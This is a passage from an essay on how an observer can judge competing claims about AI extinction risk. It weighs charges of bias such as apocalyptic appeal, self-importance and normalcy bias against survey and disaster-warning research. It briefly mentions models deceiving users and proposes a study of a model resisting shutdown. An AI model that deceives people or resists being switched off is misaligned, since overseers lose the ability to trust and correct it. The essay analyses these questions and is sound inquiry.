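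Now suppose Tom owns shares in an AI company. If the shares reduce his reliability on this question to 55%, Maria's probability of being right rises to about 55%. If they reduce it only to 65%, her probability of being right is about 45%, and she should still think Tom is more likely to be right. The numbers are invented, but the result depends on how much owning shares reduces people's accuracy, and Maria can learn that only from questions whose answers somebody has checked.

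### What is left to judge people by

A rough test of whether a fact survives the independence condition is whether someone in the other camp would have to accept it too. Several kinds of fact in the AI debate pass:

- who pays a person, whether they hold shares, and whether they depend on grants
- what they gained or gave up by taking a position, as when Coxon resigned
- how they have changed their minds, as when Yudkowsky stopped expecting superhuman AI to be friendly
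- how often they have been right on questions that now have answers, including Pinker's doubts about language models

The names of the best-known charges of bias presuppose an answer about AI risk. "Apocalyptic thinking" sounds like a fault because the listener assumes that no apocalypse is coming, and "normalcy bias" sounds like one because the listener assumes that things will stop being normal. Anyone who wants to keep these charges has to restate them in a form an opponent could check, such as whether a believer predicts disaster on most subjects, or whether a skeptic dismisses most warnings, including those that proved correct.

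Alexander's 2019 post offers some practical tests for when to raise a charge of bias. He thinks such charges are usually unproductive, partly because people can invent a bias for any view. They can say that supporters of a moon colony have watched too much science fiction, or that opponents are Luddites. But he thinks it is fair to raise a bias if it is new information, if someone can put a number on it, or if there is a less biased source to turn to. For example, he would tell people that a drug's maker paid for a study of the drug, and suggest they read studies by researchers with no link to the industry. Ng's claim that a backer of SB-1047 stood to sell compliance services could count as new information. The complaint that people fear AI because they are male does not, since those people already know they are male.

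It is hard to find a less biased source on AI risk. AI researchers know the technology, but they often work in the industry and so have a stake in the answer. Outside forecasters don't have that stake, but they usually know less about the technology.

### Does the condition leave enough?

One objection to the independence condition is that it leaves too little to go on in any dispute that matters. The restaurant bill is an isolated sum, so the friends can set it aside and still know a great deal about each other. But as Elga acknowledges, people who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about many related questions, and each thinks the other is wrong about most of them. Similarly, Maria and Tom also disagree about whether intelligence is a single quantity, whether the misbehavior of today's agents is evidence about stronger systems, and whether past predictions of doom are relevant.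 If Maria sets aside only her final estimate of AI risk, her other disagreements with Tom will still make him look unreliable. If she sets them all aside, she has little left except his employer and his general competence, and she may have no definite opinion about whether she or Tom is more likely to be right.

Even the forecasting record of the skeptics in the 2023 exercise is not an entirely neutral standard. Both camps can agree that these people were unusually accurate on questions with known answers. Someone concerned about AI may reply that skill at predicting elections and wars doesn't carry over to unprecedented events. That may be correct, but it comes close to taking a side on whether the past is a good guide to AI, which is one of the things in dispute. Maria can count the record as evidence and leave open how much weight it deserves, but she can't dismiss it because of her own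 view of AI.

Critics of the condition, including Kelly, also object that it protects absurd views. A member of the Flat Earth Society may be honest, have no financial interest in the subject and have a good record on everyday questions. If a geographer has to set aside all her reasoning about the shape of the earth, she seems to have nothing left to say against him. Defenders can answer that sailors, pilots and surveyors in many countries have checked the matter for different purposes, and nearly all of them disagree with him. She can count that as evidence against him without relying on her own reasoning about the earth's shape.

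Neither camp can use this answer against the other, because AI researchers are divided. Someone in either camp who compares the other to flat-earthers cannot cite near-unanimous testimony in support. The objection from absurd views therefore does little damage to the independence condition here, much less than the problem of having too little left to judge by.

Kelly thinks that an unbiased person is generally in a better position to resist this kind of doubt than a biased one. He may be right, but that is little help to Maria, who can't tell by introspection whether she is biased, and even less help to a reader trying to choose between her and Tom.

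### When the person with more at stake knows more

Facts about pay and career pass the test, but it isn't always clear which way they count. Alexander's 2019 post lists eight pairs of people who might debate something, with the second person in each pair more closely tied to the issue. They include:

- a plumber and a teacher on a pay cut for teachers
- a citizen and an undocumented immigrant on immigration policy
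- King Edward and a Jew on whether to expel the Jews from England
- a scientist and a tobacco executive on whether cigarettes are dangerous

By the usual idea of bias, the person with more at stake is always less trustworthy. That seems right for a tobacco executive but terrible for a Jew facing expulsion. Alexander suggests that such a person may be more biased but also better informed, and he admits that he can't find a principle for weighing bias against knowledge. He expects most people to choose whichever rule helps their side, treating closeness to the issue as a source of insight in their allies and of bias in their opponents.

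A commenter on the post resolved part of the puzzle by distinguishing questions about what to do from questions of fact. The harm to people who would be expelled is relevant to whether to expel them, but the executive's losses have no bearing on whether cigarettes are dangerous. The probability that AI causes extinction is also a question of fact, so by this reasoning a person's stake in the answer deserves no extra weight.

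People who work close to the technology may know things that others don't. Staff at AI labs see unreleased models, but they also draw salaries from the companies that build them. When skeptics say that a researcher warns about AI because of where he works, and believers say that an executive is calm because of where he works, both are pointing to someone with a financial tie and inside knowledge. An observer who discounts one of them for the tie but credits the other with the knowledge is treating like cases differently, and she can notice this without knowing anything about AI.

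### Testing whether people treat like cases alike

This rule suggests a way to measure bias without knowing the right answer, which psychologists call a *matched-information design*. They give people two pieces of information that are identical except that one supports their own side and the other supports their opponents. If people rate the version that supports their own side more highly, something other than its quality has affected the rating.

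In the classic example, from 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper asked people with strong views for or against the death penalty to rate the methods of studies on whether it deters murder. The studies were fictitious, so the experimenters could attach either result to the same method. On average, both groups thought the research was better when it supported their view. In 2003, Cohen gave Democrats and Republicans identical welfare policies and changed only which party in Congress supported them. Both groups preferred the policy when their own party supported it.

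Ditto and colleagues used experiments of this type to test whether American liberals or conservatives are more biased. They searched more than 1,500 works and kept 51 studies from 38 articles, with 18,815 participants. Most of the original researchers hadn't been interested in comparing the two sides, so the team often had to write to them for separate figures for liberals and conservatives.

They measured bias with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if people rate both versions equally and grows as they favor their own side's version more. For liberals and conservatives together, *r* was 0.245, or roughly half a standard deviation if equal numbers of people saw each version. It was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives. When the team compared the two sides within each study and then averaged, the difference was 0.009, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.020 to 0.038. On average,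 the two sides were about equally biased by this measure.

Individual studies vary widely around these averages. In one study of health care opinions, conservatives scored 0.449 for bias and liberals 0.106. In another, on several social policies, liberals scored 0.536 while conservatives slightly favored the other side's information. Ditto and colleagues estimate that the true difference between the two groups in any one study could plausibly be as large as 0.175 in either direction.

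### The charge of false equivalence

Jonathan Baron and John Jost respond in *False Equivalence* that the 51 studies used topics and materials chosen for other purposes and in ways that made a difference between liberals and conservatives unlikely to appear. They also argue that this kind of bias isn't irrational, because people should judge new information partly by what they already know. In their view, it makes no sense to talk of bias without standards of accuracy and consistency. They think the evidence suggests that liberals in current American politics have better habits of reasoning.

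Ditto and his co-authors point out in their reply, *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), that the topics included abortion, gun control, immigration, global warming and many other major disputes. They don't think anyone could define a representative sample of all political questions. They think a fair comparison must give both sides similar motives and an equal opportunity to show bias, and they had looked for studies that did so.

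On rationality, they answer that Bayes' theorem doesn't tell people to judge the strength of new evidence (its likelihood ratio) by whether it agrees with their prior. Someone who did that consistently could never learn that he was wrong. The team therefore included studies in which people rated the information itself, and left out those that measured only people's opinions after reading it. They add that psychologists already accept this design as evidence of prejudice, for example when people give the same essay a lower mark if they think a woman wrote it.

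The reply is strong, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because people are often unsure whether a study is sound, and its result can be evidence about that. Suppose a study has a 50% chance of being sound. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time and an unsound one only half the time. The study finds that some claim is true. A person who thought the claim 90% likely beforehand should now put the chance that the study is sound at about 62%. A person who thought it only 10% likely should put it at about 26%. Both have applied Bayes' theorem correctly, yet they rate the same study very differently.

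The believer and the doubter should still agree on how strongly the report supports the claim, whatever they believed beforehand. In this example, the report is 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, so the believer should move from 90% to about 95% and the doubter from 10% to about 21%. The doubter may reasonably call the study weak, but he can't reasonably ignore it or become more certain that the claim is false. An experiment that records people's beliefs before and after they see the evidence can therefore detect biases that ratings of quality would leave in doubt.

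### What carries over to AI

The 51 studies cover American politics, not AI, so the near-zero difference in bias between the two sides is not direct evidence about the concerned and the skeptics. The results also varied widely between studies, which is another reason not to assume that two camps on a new subject will be equally biased. It is better supported that people on both sides of a dispute judge information more favorably when it agrees with their views. This appeared in 39 of the 51 samples and in every subgroup when the team divided the studies by method or subject. It would be surprising if either camp in the AI debate were an exception.

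The design would transfer well to AI risk. Experimenters could write two versions of a report on whether an AI model resists being switched off, with the same method but different results. The model would resist in 2 of 100 trials in one version and in 60 of 100 in the other. They could give the versions at random to people in both camps, ask them to rate the method, and record their estimates of the risk before and after. They could then compare how harshly skeptics rated the method when the result was 60 with how harshly the concerned rated it when the result was 2, without knowing the true risk of extinction.

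It would be hard to make the versions equally unwelcome to both sides. A result of 2 in 100 might barely trouble people concerned about AI risk, who could say that one failure is enough, while 60 in 100 might trouble skeptics a lot. Skeptics would then look more biased because their version was more unwelcome.

Such an experiment would also test only how people judge evidence they are given. Ditto and colleagues note that people can be biased in what they choose to read and in what they remember. In the AI debate, they may also be biased in which jobs they take and whom they spend time with.

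Even if both camps were equally biased in all these ways, one might still make more errors than the other. *Susceptibility of Conservatives to Political Misperceptions* raises this possibility for American politics. If the political falsehoods that get the most attention mostly favor conservatives, conservatives will end up with more false beliefs than equally biased liberals, because their bias will lead them to accept those falsehoods while liberals' bias leads them to reject them. Likewise, if most of the bad arguments about AI in circulation are alarming, people worried about AI will absorb more errors than equally biased skeptics. The reverse will happen if most are reassuring.

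## Checking the charges of apocalyptic appeal and self-importance

Charges about people's psychology often come with a plausible story but no measurements. An observer can check such a story by asking whether the accused are exposed to the pressure it describes, which way that pressure pushes them, and whether people who feel it more strongly give higher estimates of the risk. She can do this without having her own estimate.

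### How common end-of-the-world belief is

In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 39% of American adults said "we are living in the end times" and 58% said we are not. Good Faith Media's *A Third of U.S. Adults, Half of Christians* (2022) reports that 76% of Protestants in historically Black churches and 63% of evangelicals agreed, but so did 30% of people with no religion.

Matthew Billet and three other psychologists surveyed 1,409 American adults for *End of world beliefs are common*. About a third expected the world to end in their lifetime. Petrova (2026) adds in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that nonreligious participants felt the end was further away than religious participants did.

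People often hold these beliefs without acting on them. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Dreaming of the End of the World* (2024) describes an Ipsos poll from May 2012, in which one in seven people around the world said the end was near and 8% expected it that December, when the Mayan calendar reset. Few of them seem to have taken out large loans that they expected never to repay. *Dreaming of the End of the World* suggests that some people may enjoy such predictions more than they fear them. Coxon gave up his job, which suggests that he isn't one of them, though it doesn't show that he read the evidence correctly.

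Some AI researchers probably have a taste for apocalypse, since it is so common. To explain why some researchers are concerned and others aren't, it would also have to be more common among the concerned. Suppose 400 of 1,000 researchers have the taste and 200 of them are concerned about AI, as are 180 (30%) of the other 600. That makes 380 concerned researchers. Without the taste, 30% of the 400 would have been concerned, which is 120 instead of 200, so the taste accounts for at most 80 of the 380, about a fifth. If the rate were 30% in both groups, it would account for none. Nobody seems to have collected the real figures.

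### Whether AI risk resembles a religion

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI* that popular books by roboticists and futurists, such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, resemble ancient Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. Both describe the present world as badly flawed, predict that a perfect one will soon replace it, and promise people new and better bodies. In the futurists' version, people get these bodies by moving their minds into machines.

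An essay published by the Social Science Research Council lists the stages that end-time stories share, including a prophecy, a time of suffering, a moment when humanity's survival is at stake, and an intervention that decides the outcome. Warnings about AI fit this outline fairly well, but so would a true warning about an asteroid. Astronomers would announce it, people would panic, everyone would be in danger, and perhaps a rocket would save them. Since both true and false warnings can follow the outline, a warning's fit with it is very weak evidence about whether to believe the warning. The resemblance also doesn't show that a religious temperament caused anyone's belief.

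The resemblance to religious prophecy is also incomplete. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, point out that many religious traditions describe terrible but temporary upheavals, and that thinkers only began to consider human extinction in the Enlightenment. Yudkowsky and Soares also offer no reward for belief, because in their account AI kills the people who believed the warning along with everyone else.

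Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a more careful comparison. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, and say critics tell them their work will destroy the world. They call Yudkowsky and Soares's method "more theology than science", by which they mean that Yudkowsky and Soares develop theories about immensely powerful beings that don't exist, support them with parables and long chains of abstract reasoning, and conclude that people must either solve the problem completely or die. They don't simply mean that the method sounds religious or is wrong. They wouldn't call belief in a flat Earth theological, because flat-earthers at least start from something they observe.

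Barnett and his co-founders also argue that the theory can't be tested. Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behavior by chatbots as evidence of alien motives, but explain friendly behavior by saying that the companies trained the chatbots to seem friendly. Barnett and his co-founders answer that the same reasoning would cast suspicion on a coworker who brings cookies to the office, since he might be planning to poison everyone.

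One reader replied that some arguments about AI have to be logical rather than empirical, because the dangerous behavior may not appear until systems are very capable. He added that when researchers produce such behavior in experiments, critics dismiss the experiments as artificial. That is a fair reason to consider the theory, but not to be as confident in it as Soares, who told the Vox journalist Sigal Samuel that the chance of extinction was "above 95 percent".

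The Mechanize essay mostly attacks an argument rather than alleging bias, and it applies only to people who rely on that argument. Someone who puts the risk at 10% because today's models sometimes deceive their users and nobody knows how to rule out worse isn't reasoning from parables, so the essay's criticism doesn't apply to them.

Samuel, in *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, found it hard to weigh the doomers' view against the view that AI is a normal technology that society will adapt to, because each seemed to explain everything. She compares them to the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, but never both at once. Her headline names only the doomers, but she describes the other side as a worldview too, with its own foundational assumptions and ways of interpreting evidence. She thinks readers have to examine the parts of both stories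 to find the faulty ones.

### The record of failed apocalypses

Ben Landau-Taylor's essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026) makes a historical case for the appeal of doom. He finds no popular fear before the First World War that technology would destroy civilization. In the 1860s intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public hardly noticed. After 1918 nearly every thinker in the West seemed to fear that new weapons would end civilization, and in 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that air power would wipe out European civilization in the next war.

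The next war was terrible, but Landau-Taylor estimates that it killed about 7% of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the 1600s. People later feared nuclear fallout, overpopulation, running out of raw materials, pollution, nuclear winter, global warming and now AI. He says people lose interest in a predicted apocalypse if it hasn't happened within twenty or thirty years.

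Landau-Taylor also describes how a careful argument turns into a frightening one. Intellectuals show that some process would destroy civilization if it went far enough, and then a few of them describe how this could happen within a decade or two. They usually include caveats, but journalists, activists and novelists leave them out. He thinks the weak step is the move from "possible in principle" to "happening soon".

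The record of failed doomsday predictions is less damning than it looks. If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be around to record it, so any list of such predictions will contain only failures. This doesn't excuse failed predictions of milder disasters, such as mass starvation in the 1970s, because people would have survived to see them come true.

Some predictions also failed because people acted on them. Landau-Taylor himself notes that wealthy countries required industry to clean up its pollution in the 1970s, and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Such warnings shouldn't count as false alarms, because the dangers were real.

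The record supports lower confidence in popular predictions of imminent doom before we look at their details, but Landau-Taylor doesn't claim that it settles the question about AI. He says that each prediction needs judging on its technical merits, that the destructive power of technology does grow, and that we are surely closer to a catastrophe than people were in 1918.

If the people who warn about AI tended to believe every warning, they should also worry more than others about unrelated catastrophes. YouGov found that 63% of Americans who often use AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never use them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, at 70% and 69%. So a general tendency to believe warnings of catastrophe can't easily explain the gap on AI, although people who never use AI were also less concerned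 about some other causes of extinction.

### Which way apocalyptic appeal pushes

Billet and his colleagues found that end-of-the-world beliefs push people in different directions depending on what they think will happen. They measured how soon participants expect the end, whether they think humans or a divine power will cause it, how much control they feel over it, and whether they expect it to be good or bad. Each participant then read about one of five kinds of global risk and rated its severity and how far governments should go to prevent it.

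According to Petrova, people who thought the end of the world was near, or that humans would cause it, rated the risks as more severe. People who thought a divine power would cause it were less willing to support extreme measures to stop it. These patterns remained after controlling for neuroticism, political conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism.

In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet says that people who expect the world to end in their lifetime see risks such as AI as more severe. This would support the skeptics if the expectation makes people more worried about AI, but the worry could also produce the expectation. Someone who has concluded that AI will probably kill everyone by 2040 will naturally say that the world may end in her lifetime. The survey also grouped AI with disinformation, so it doesn't isolate fear of extinction by AI.

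Many stories about the end of the world promise a better one afterward, and this promise can make people want to get there sooner. Participants who thought the end would be good were more willing to tolerate global risks. Puzzlingly, they also supported more extreme action against those risks. Billet told DW that people can tolerate threats that distress others if they believe they have a personal role in the apocalypse and that a utopia will follow. This could describe some of the people who build AI.

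Yudkowsky's history shows how the same hopes can lead to different conclusions. Samuel reports that Yudkowsky first wanted to speed up the creation of superintelligent AI, and that he still believes humanity needs it to settle other solar systems before the sun dies, though he now thinks nobody knows how to make it safe. Landau-Taylor says that Yudkowsky's predictions helped inspire Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei to found AI companies.

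A Religion News Service article argues that visions of an AI apocalypse make the technology seem powerful and inevitable, and that some people respond by trying to control it themselves. It also reports that the AI critics Emily Bender and Alex Hanna accuse some optimists of treating AI as a god.

Opponents of slowing down AI also have apocalyptic stories. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) mentions that the investor Peter Thiel gave lectures in 2025 warning of a Luddite antichrist.

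A person who expects AI to bring a utopia has a reason to hope that the danger is small, and that hope can lead to motivated reasoning. Apocalyptic appeal could therefore bias both camps. Still, someone can want to build AI quickly without thinking it safe. Amodei, for example, runs an AI company and warns about the risk.

### Fear with personal roots

Some explanations of this kind come from people who are themselves worried about AI. One contributor to a Rationalist forum suggested that many very smart people carry trauma from before they could speak, and that it affects how they see reality. On this account, fear of AI is partly distress from infancy, expressed through sophisticated arguments.

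One reader replied that this was Bulverism, because it finds no fault in anyone's argument. He pointed out that people outside the community see a danger from AI too, and asked how the Rationalists' childhoods could make those people's arguments wrong. He also thought the suggestion that the people concerned can't judge their own arguments came close to gaslighting. If someone accepts that suggestion, nothing she says in defense of her view can count.

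The post *Paranoia, Cognitive Biases, and Catastrophic Thought Patterns* compares extreme fear of AI to paranoid personality disorder, on the grounds that many believers see AI as a malevolent force waiting to betray humanity. This describes some believers but misses the main argument, in which AI kills people without malice, as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

### What studies of personality and religion have found

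No published study seems to compare people's personality or religious belief with their numerical estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction. The closest studies measure general attitudes to AI.

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 American adults in June 2023. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, reports that most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". People who were more neurotic or lonelier viewed AI less favorably, while those who were more agreeable, more sociable or more familiar with technology viewed it more favorably.

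In *GAAIS-J*, a Japanese study of attitudes to generative AI, neuroticism had a correlation of 0.141 with negative attitudes. This fits the charge that anxious people are more alarmed, but the effect may be small, since differences in neuroticism account for about 2% of the differences in attitude.

Religious people also tend to view AI more negatively. *God or the Machine?* (2026) found that the more religious people were, the more anxious they were about AI in a representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, and the more they saw it as a threat in a sample of 411 religious Americans. The researchers suggest that moral attitudes to interfering with nature may partly explain this. This differs from the charge that AI has replaced religion for the Rationalists.

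A reader of the 2023 forecasting exercise proposed a test that would come closer. The two camps made similar predictions about the years up to 2030 but very different ones about extinction by 2100, and eight weeks of discussion barely changed their minds. The reader guessed that lasting personality differences were responsible. Neurotic people may assume the world is dangerous, and people open to new experiences may take strange ideas more seriously.

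It would be easy to give the participants a personality test but hard to interpret the results. In the Japanese study, people who were more open to experience had fewer negative attitudes to AI, which is the opposite of what the reader's theory would suggest if negative attitudes and risk estimates measured similar things. If open people did give higher estimates, skeptics could say they are gullible, and the concerned could say everyone else is closed-minded.

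### Self-importance

The investor Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of the charge of self-importance in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He credits the mathematician John von Neumann with saying, of Robert Oppenheimer's guilt over the atomic bomb, that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. Andreessen thinks that warning about the danger of their own work lets people stress its importance without sounding boastful. He advises readers to watch what such people do, since many of them go on building or funding AI.

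The science writer Philip Ball makes a related charge in an October 2026 article in Prospect. He says technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men who create things nobody else can understand, and now seem to believe it themselves. In his view, they imply that AI is so dangerous precisely because their "special genius" produced it. Ball adds that the line between people who promote AI and people who fear it is less clear than it seems, because both groups proclaim its power.

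This pressure plausibly affects people who work on AI, because most people like to think their work matters. But if Ball is right that both groups exaggerate AI's power, self-importance may not raise their estimates of extinction risk. Those estimates depend on how likely AI is to become extremely powerful and how likely people are to lose control of it if it does. Pride in one's own technology should raise the first probability and lower the second, because a proud engineer thinks she can control what she builds.

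Suppose an engineer without this pride would give extremely powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 10% chance of causing extinction. Her overall estimate of the risk of extinction from AI would be 5%. If pride raises the 50% to 90% and cuts the 10% to 5%, her overall estimate becomes 4.5%. She now talks about AI as if it were the most important invention in history, but her estimate of the risk has hardly changed. With other numbers, pride could raise or lower that estimate.

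The incentives are different for someone whose job is to make AI safe. She matters most if the danger is serious and she can do something about it, so pride might make her overestimate both the danger and her ability to reduce it. Pride gives her much less reason to believe that disaster is nearly certain, because then her work would be useless. Samuel writes that Yudkowsky now despairs of even the most well-intentioned safety efforts, including the field he spent two decades building. He may still enjoy being the person who saw the danger coming, but if he wanted to see himself as a savior, he would want to believe that he could succeed.

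Optimists can feel important too. Andreessen argues that AI will save the world, and he invests in companies that make it. If a sense of mission is a reason to discount a researcher's warnings, it is also a reason to discount Andreessen's reassurance.

There is little evidence on whether people with a higher opinion of themselves worry more about AI. Guingrich and Graziano found that people with better social health, which included higher self-esteem, were more positive about AI. This counts only slightly against the charge of self-importance, because liking oneself is different from believing that one's work will decide the fate of humanity.

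### Which believers the charges fit

Both charges fit people whose friendships, reputation and sense of purpose depend on AI being dangerous. Many Rationalists are in that position. Newport points out that anyone in their circles who spoke calmly would seem uninformed, which is a reason to expect some pressure toward alarm.

The charges apply much less to the typical AI researcher, who gives a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome in a survey and works on something else. The answer is usually anonymous, so it can't win praise, and a 10% chance is far from a prediction that catastrophe will happen. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study by Field found that experts disagree about the risk partly because some have had more exposure than others to the main arguments about AI safety. The arguments may have persuaded those experts, or experts who were already worried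 may have sought out the arguments.

Judging the Rationalists by their most extreme members is also unfair. Abrams describes the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths. Their leader came out of the Rationalist community and embraced violence to stop AI, but Abrams notes that this leader doesn't represent the community as a whole.

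## Checking the charges of normalcy bias and professional identity

Since the 1950s, sociologists have studied how people respond to disaster warnings, so the charge of normalcy bias has more research behind it than the charge of apocalyptic appeal. The charge of professional identity has very little research behind it, but a famous AI researcher has described the pressure from personal experience. The three questions about apocalyptic appeal, on exposure, direction and strength, also apply to both charges.

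### How people respond to disaster warnings

On 16 June 1965 a flood struck Denver, and about 3,700 families left their homes. Drabek and Boggs (1968), in *Families in Disaster*, interviewed a random sample of 278 of these families. The families first responded to the warnings with marked disbelief, whatever the source. Since every family in the sample left, the study covers people who were slow to believe a warning but not those who never believed it.

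Other hazards seem to produce similar behavior. Mileti and Peek (2000) conclude from a large body of research that people respond to warnings of floods, earthquakes, tornadoes, explosions and toxic chemicals according to the same principles. Osanai (2014), in *正常化の偏見と防災情報の有効性*, a Japanese article on normalcy bias and disaster information, reports that only 1 to 2% of people evacuated after landslide warnings over roughly five years. He gives normalcy bias as one explanation. In his account, people protect themselves from stress by deciding that the abnormal situation isn't real, much as someone whose old clothes feel tight decides that the clothes shrank in the wash.

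If people doubt a warning about a flood that is hours away, they may well doubt one about a technology whose worst effects could be decades away. But the Denver warning came true, so the disbelief may look less reasonable than it was. Suppose a town receives 100 warnings and five come true. A resident who doubts all of them is right 95 times, but researchers who visit only after real disasters will see only the five times he was wrong.

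### A false alarm in Chicago

On 22 September 1959 the Chicago White Sox won baseball's American League after many years of trying. The city's fire commissioner, who also ran its civil defense, celebrated by sounding the air-raid sirens for five minutes at 10:30 at night. Hardly anyone had been warned, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was visiting the United States.

For *Joy in Mudville* (1960), NORC researchers at the University of Chicago interviewed 241 heads of household, 197 of whom had heard the sirens. Of those who heard them, 102 thought at some point that the alert might be real, and about half of these were at least fairly certain it was. Very few did anything to protect themselves, though many turned on the radio, looked out into the street or asked someone nearby. Those who didn't protect themselves said that they weren't sure enough, that nothing else confirmed the alert,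 or that they could do nothing useful.

The Chicagoans doubted the warning and looked for confirmation, and they were right that there was no attack. If the attack had been real, researchers would have called the same behavior normalcy bias, so disbelief alone isn't enough to identify the bias. The Chicagoans were not necessarily all reasonable, though, since anyone who was fairly certain that bombers were coming had good reason to go down to the basement.

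People's memories also change to fit what happened. In interviews five to thirteen weeks after the event, some of the Chicagoans insisted that they had thought of the baseball game from the start, but later said they had been sure because they had looked up and seen no planes. Yamori (2009), in *Revisiting the concept of normalcy bias*, argues that the bias isn't strong while people are facing an alert, and that it develops afterward as they try to make sense of the emergency. If so, part of what looks like bias in disaster studies comes from hindsight.

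How seriously people took such sirens depended heavily on how likely they already thought war was, according to an article on the history site Bunk about a 1961 study of unplanned alerts. The article calls this reasoning fallacious because most people have little idea of what is happening on the other side of the world. But under Bayes' theorem, a person with a low prior should need more evidence. The weakness is in the prior, which may have no basis. The same is true of AI skeptics who begin with a low prior, so an observer should ask what that prior is based on.

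A siren is also a poor model for AI because it demands a decision within minutes. A pandemic is a closer model. In *Is There a Normality Bias in the Spread of COVID-19*, Toyama and Nagamine (2022) surveyed 710 adults in Tokyo and concluded that normality bias can appear even in a long-lasting event. But the pandemic was already under way, and playing down a danger that has arrived is different from doubting that a predicted one will come.

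### The case for expecting things to continue

Skeptics can defend the habit of expecting things to stay the same. Most predicted upheavals don't happen, so a person who expects next year to resemble this one will usually be right, and more often than many people who study each prediction carefully.

Alexander answers this defense in *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, a 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten. He imagines a security guard who hears noises every night. The noise has always been the wind, so the guard stops checking. He is right 99.9% of the time, but the owner could replace him with a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it. Alexander's list of similar rules includes "This potential threat won't destroy the world."

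In another of his examples, a volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any year. Honest experts occasionally report that the lava looks odd. Members of a secret cult always report that the volcano is not erupting, because a rock tells them so. The island's queens promote the cultists, who have never been wrong, and demote the experts who raise false alarms. After five hundred years the volcano erupts and kills everyone. The cult had about a 61% chance of getting through five hundred years without a mistake, so its perfect record was weak evidence of skill.

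The cultists always reassure the queen, whether or not an eruption is coming, so their advice has a likelihood ratio of 1 and she learns nothing from it. Suppose an honest expert raises the alarm before half of all eruptions and in 2% of other years. Her alarm has a likelihood ratio of 25, which increases the probability of an eruption from 0.1% to about 2.4%. She will give about 40 false alarms for every correct one, but hers is the only advice that helps the queen estimate the risk.

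Alexander also warns about counting the same rule several times. A listener who starts out 99.9% sure that nothing will happen may hear several experts agree and become 99.999% sure. If the experts were all using the rule she started with, she should have stayed at 99.9%. This could happen among skeptics of AI risk who all reason that predicted apocalypses don't arrive, and equally among believers who all learned the same argument from Yudkowsky.

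The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defends the rock in *Rock is Strong*. He argues that a guard who would otherwise suspect a robbery half the time benefits from a reminder that robberies are rare, provided he still reacts when someone shouts "Stop, thief!" Mowshowitz adds that people who keep score would catch a forecaster who denied that anything would change, because a forecaster who gives every upheaval a probability near zero scores very badly the first time one happens.

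How much he loses depends on the scoring rule. A common one, the Brier score, averages the squared errors, so lower is better. Suppose three of 100 unlikely upheavals happen. A forecaster who gave each one 0.1% scores 0.0299, and one who gave each the correct 3% scores 0.0291. The first forecaster's probabilities were 30 times too low, but his score is only slightly worse. Other scoring rules would penalize him much more. A good Brier score on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence of whether a skeptic's 0.12% for extinction by AI should be 3%.

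Alexander's argument shows that a rule can't reveal the exception, but it doesn't show that AI is the exception. Anyone who predicted the end of the world could have used the same argument. A listener who learns that a skeptic is only repeating the rule is left with her prior that AI is the exception, which may be very low.

Two people who both think a danger is unlikely can still disagree about whether to take precautions. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, retells a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, when Fermi put the possibility of a nuclear chain reaction at 10%. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would happen and prepare. A skeptic who calls AI risk "too speculative to act on" may be taking Fermi's view of caution, which needn't involve any bias about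 the probability.

### Which skeptics normalcy bias fits

Nobody has experienced the end of the world, so normalcy bias probably affects both camps and pushes both toward low estimates of the risk. Like the taste for apocalypse, it can explain why they disagree only if one camp has more of it, and nobody seems to have measured whether one does.

The charge of normalcy bias best fits people who say only that earlier predictions of doom failed and would say the same about any new one. It fits poorly when a skeptic gives specific reasons, such as that an AI would need people to build things for it. It fits the skeptics in the 2023 forecasting exercise only loosely, since they largely agreed with the concerned group about the years up to 2030. Their 0.12% estimate doesn't show whether they were biased, because a person could reach a number like that by careful study or by dismissing every prediction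 of doom.

A better test would describe past warnings to skeptics without naming them, including some that came true, and ask which ones deserved attention. Suppose a group of skeptics dismisses 95% of the false warnings and 60% of the true ones. If a listener thinks a warning has a 10% chance of being true, the group's dismissal should lower that estimate to about 6.6%. If the group dismisses 95% of both, its dismissals carry no information, and the estimate should stay at 10%. The test could include pandemics, floods and financial crises, but no human extinctions, so a skeptic who did well might still be poor at judging the warning about AI.

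### When the danger is one's own work

Bengio's account is the most useful evidence about the pressure of professional identity because he says he felt it. He began his research career in 1986, and in 2018 he shared the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Hinton and Yann LeCun. His *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023) describes how he came to fear the technology he had helped to create.

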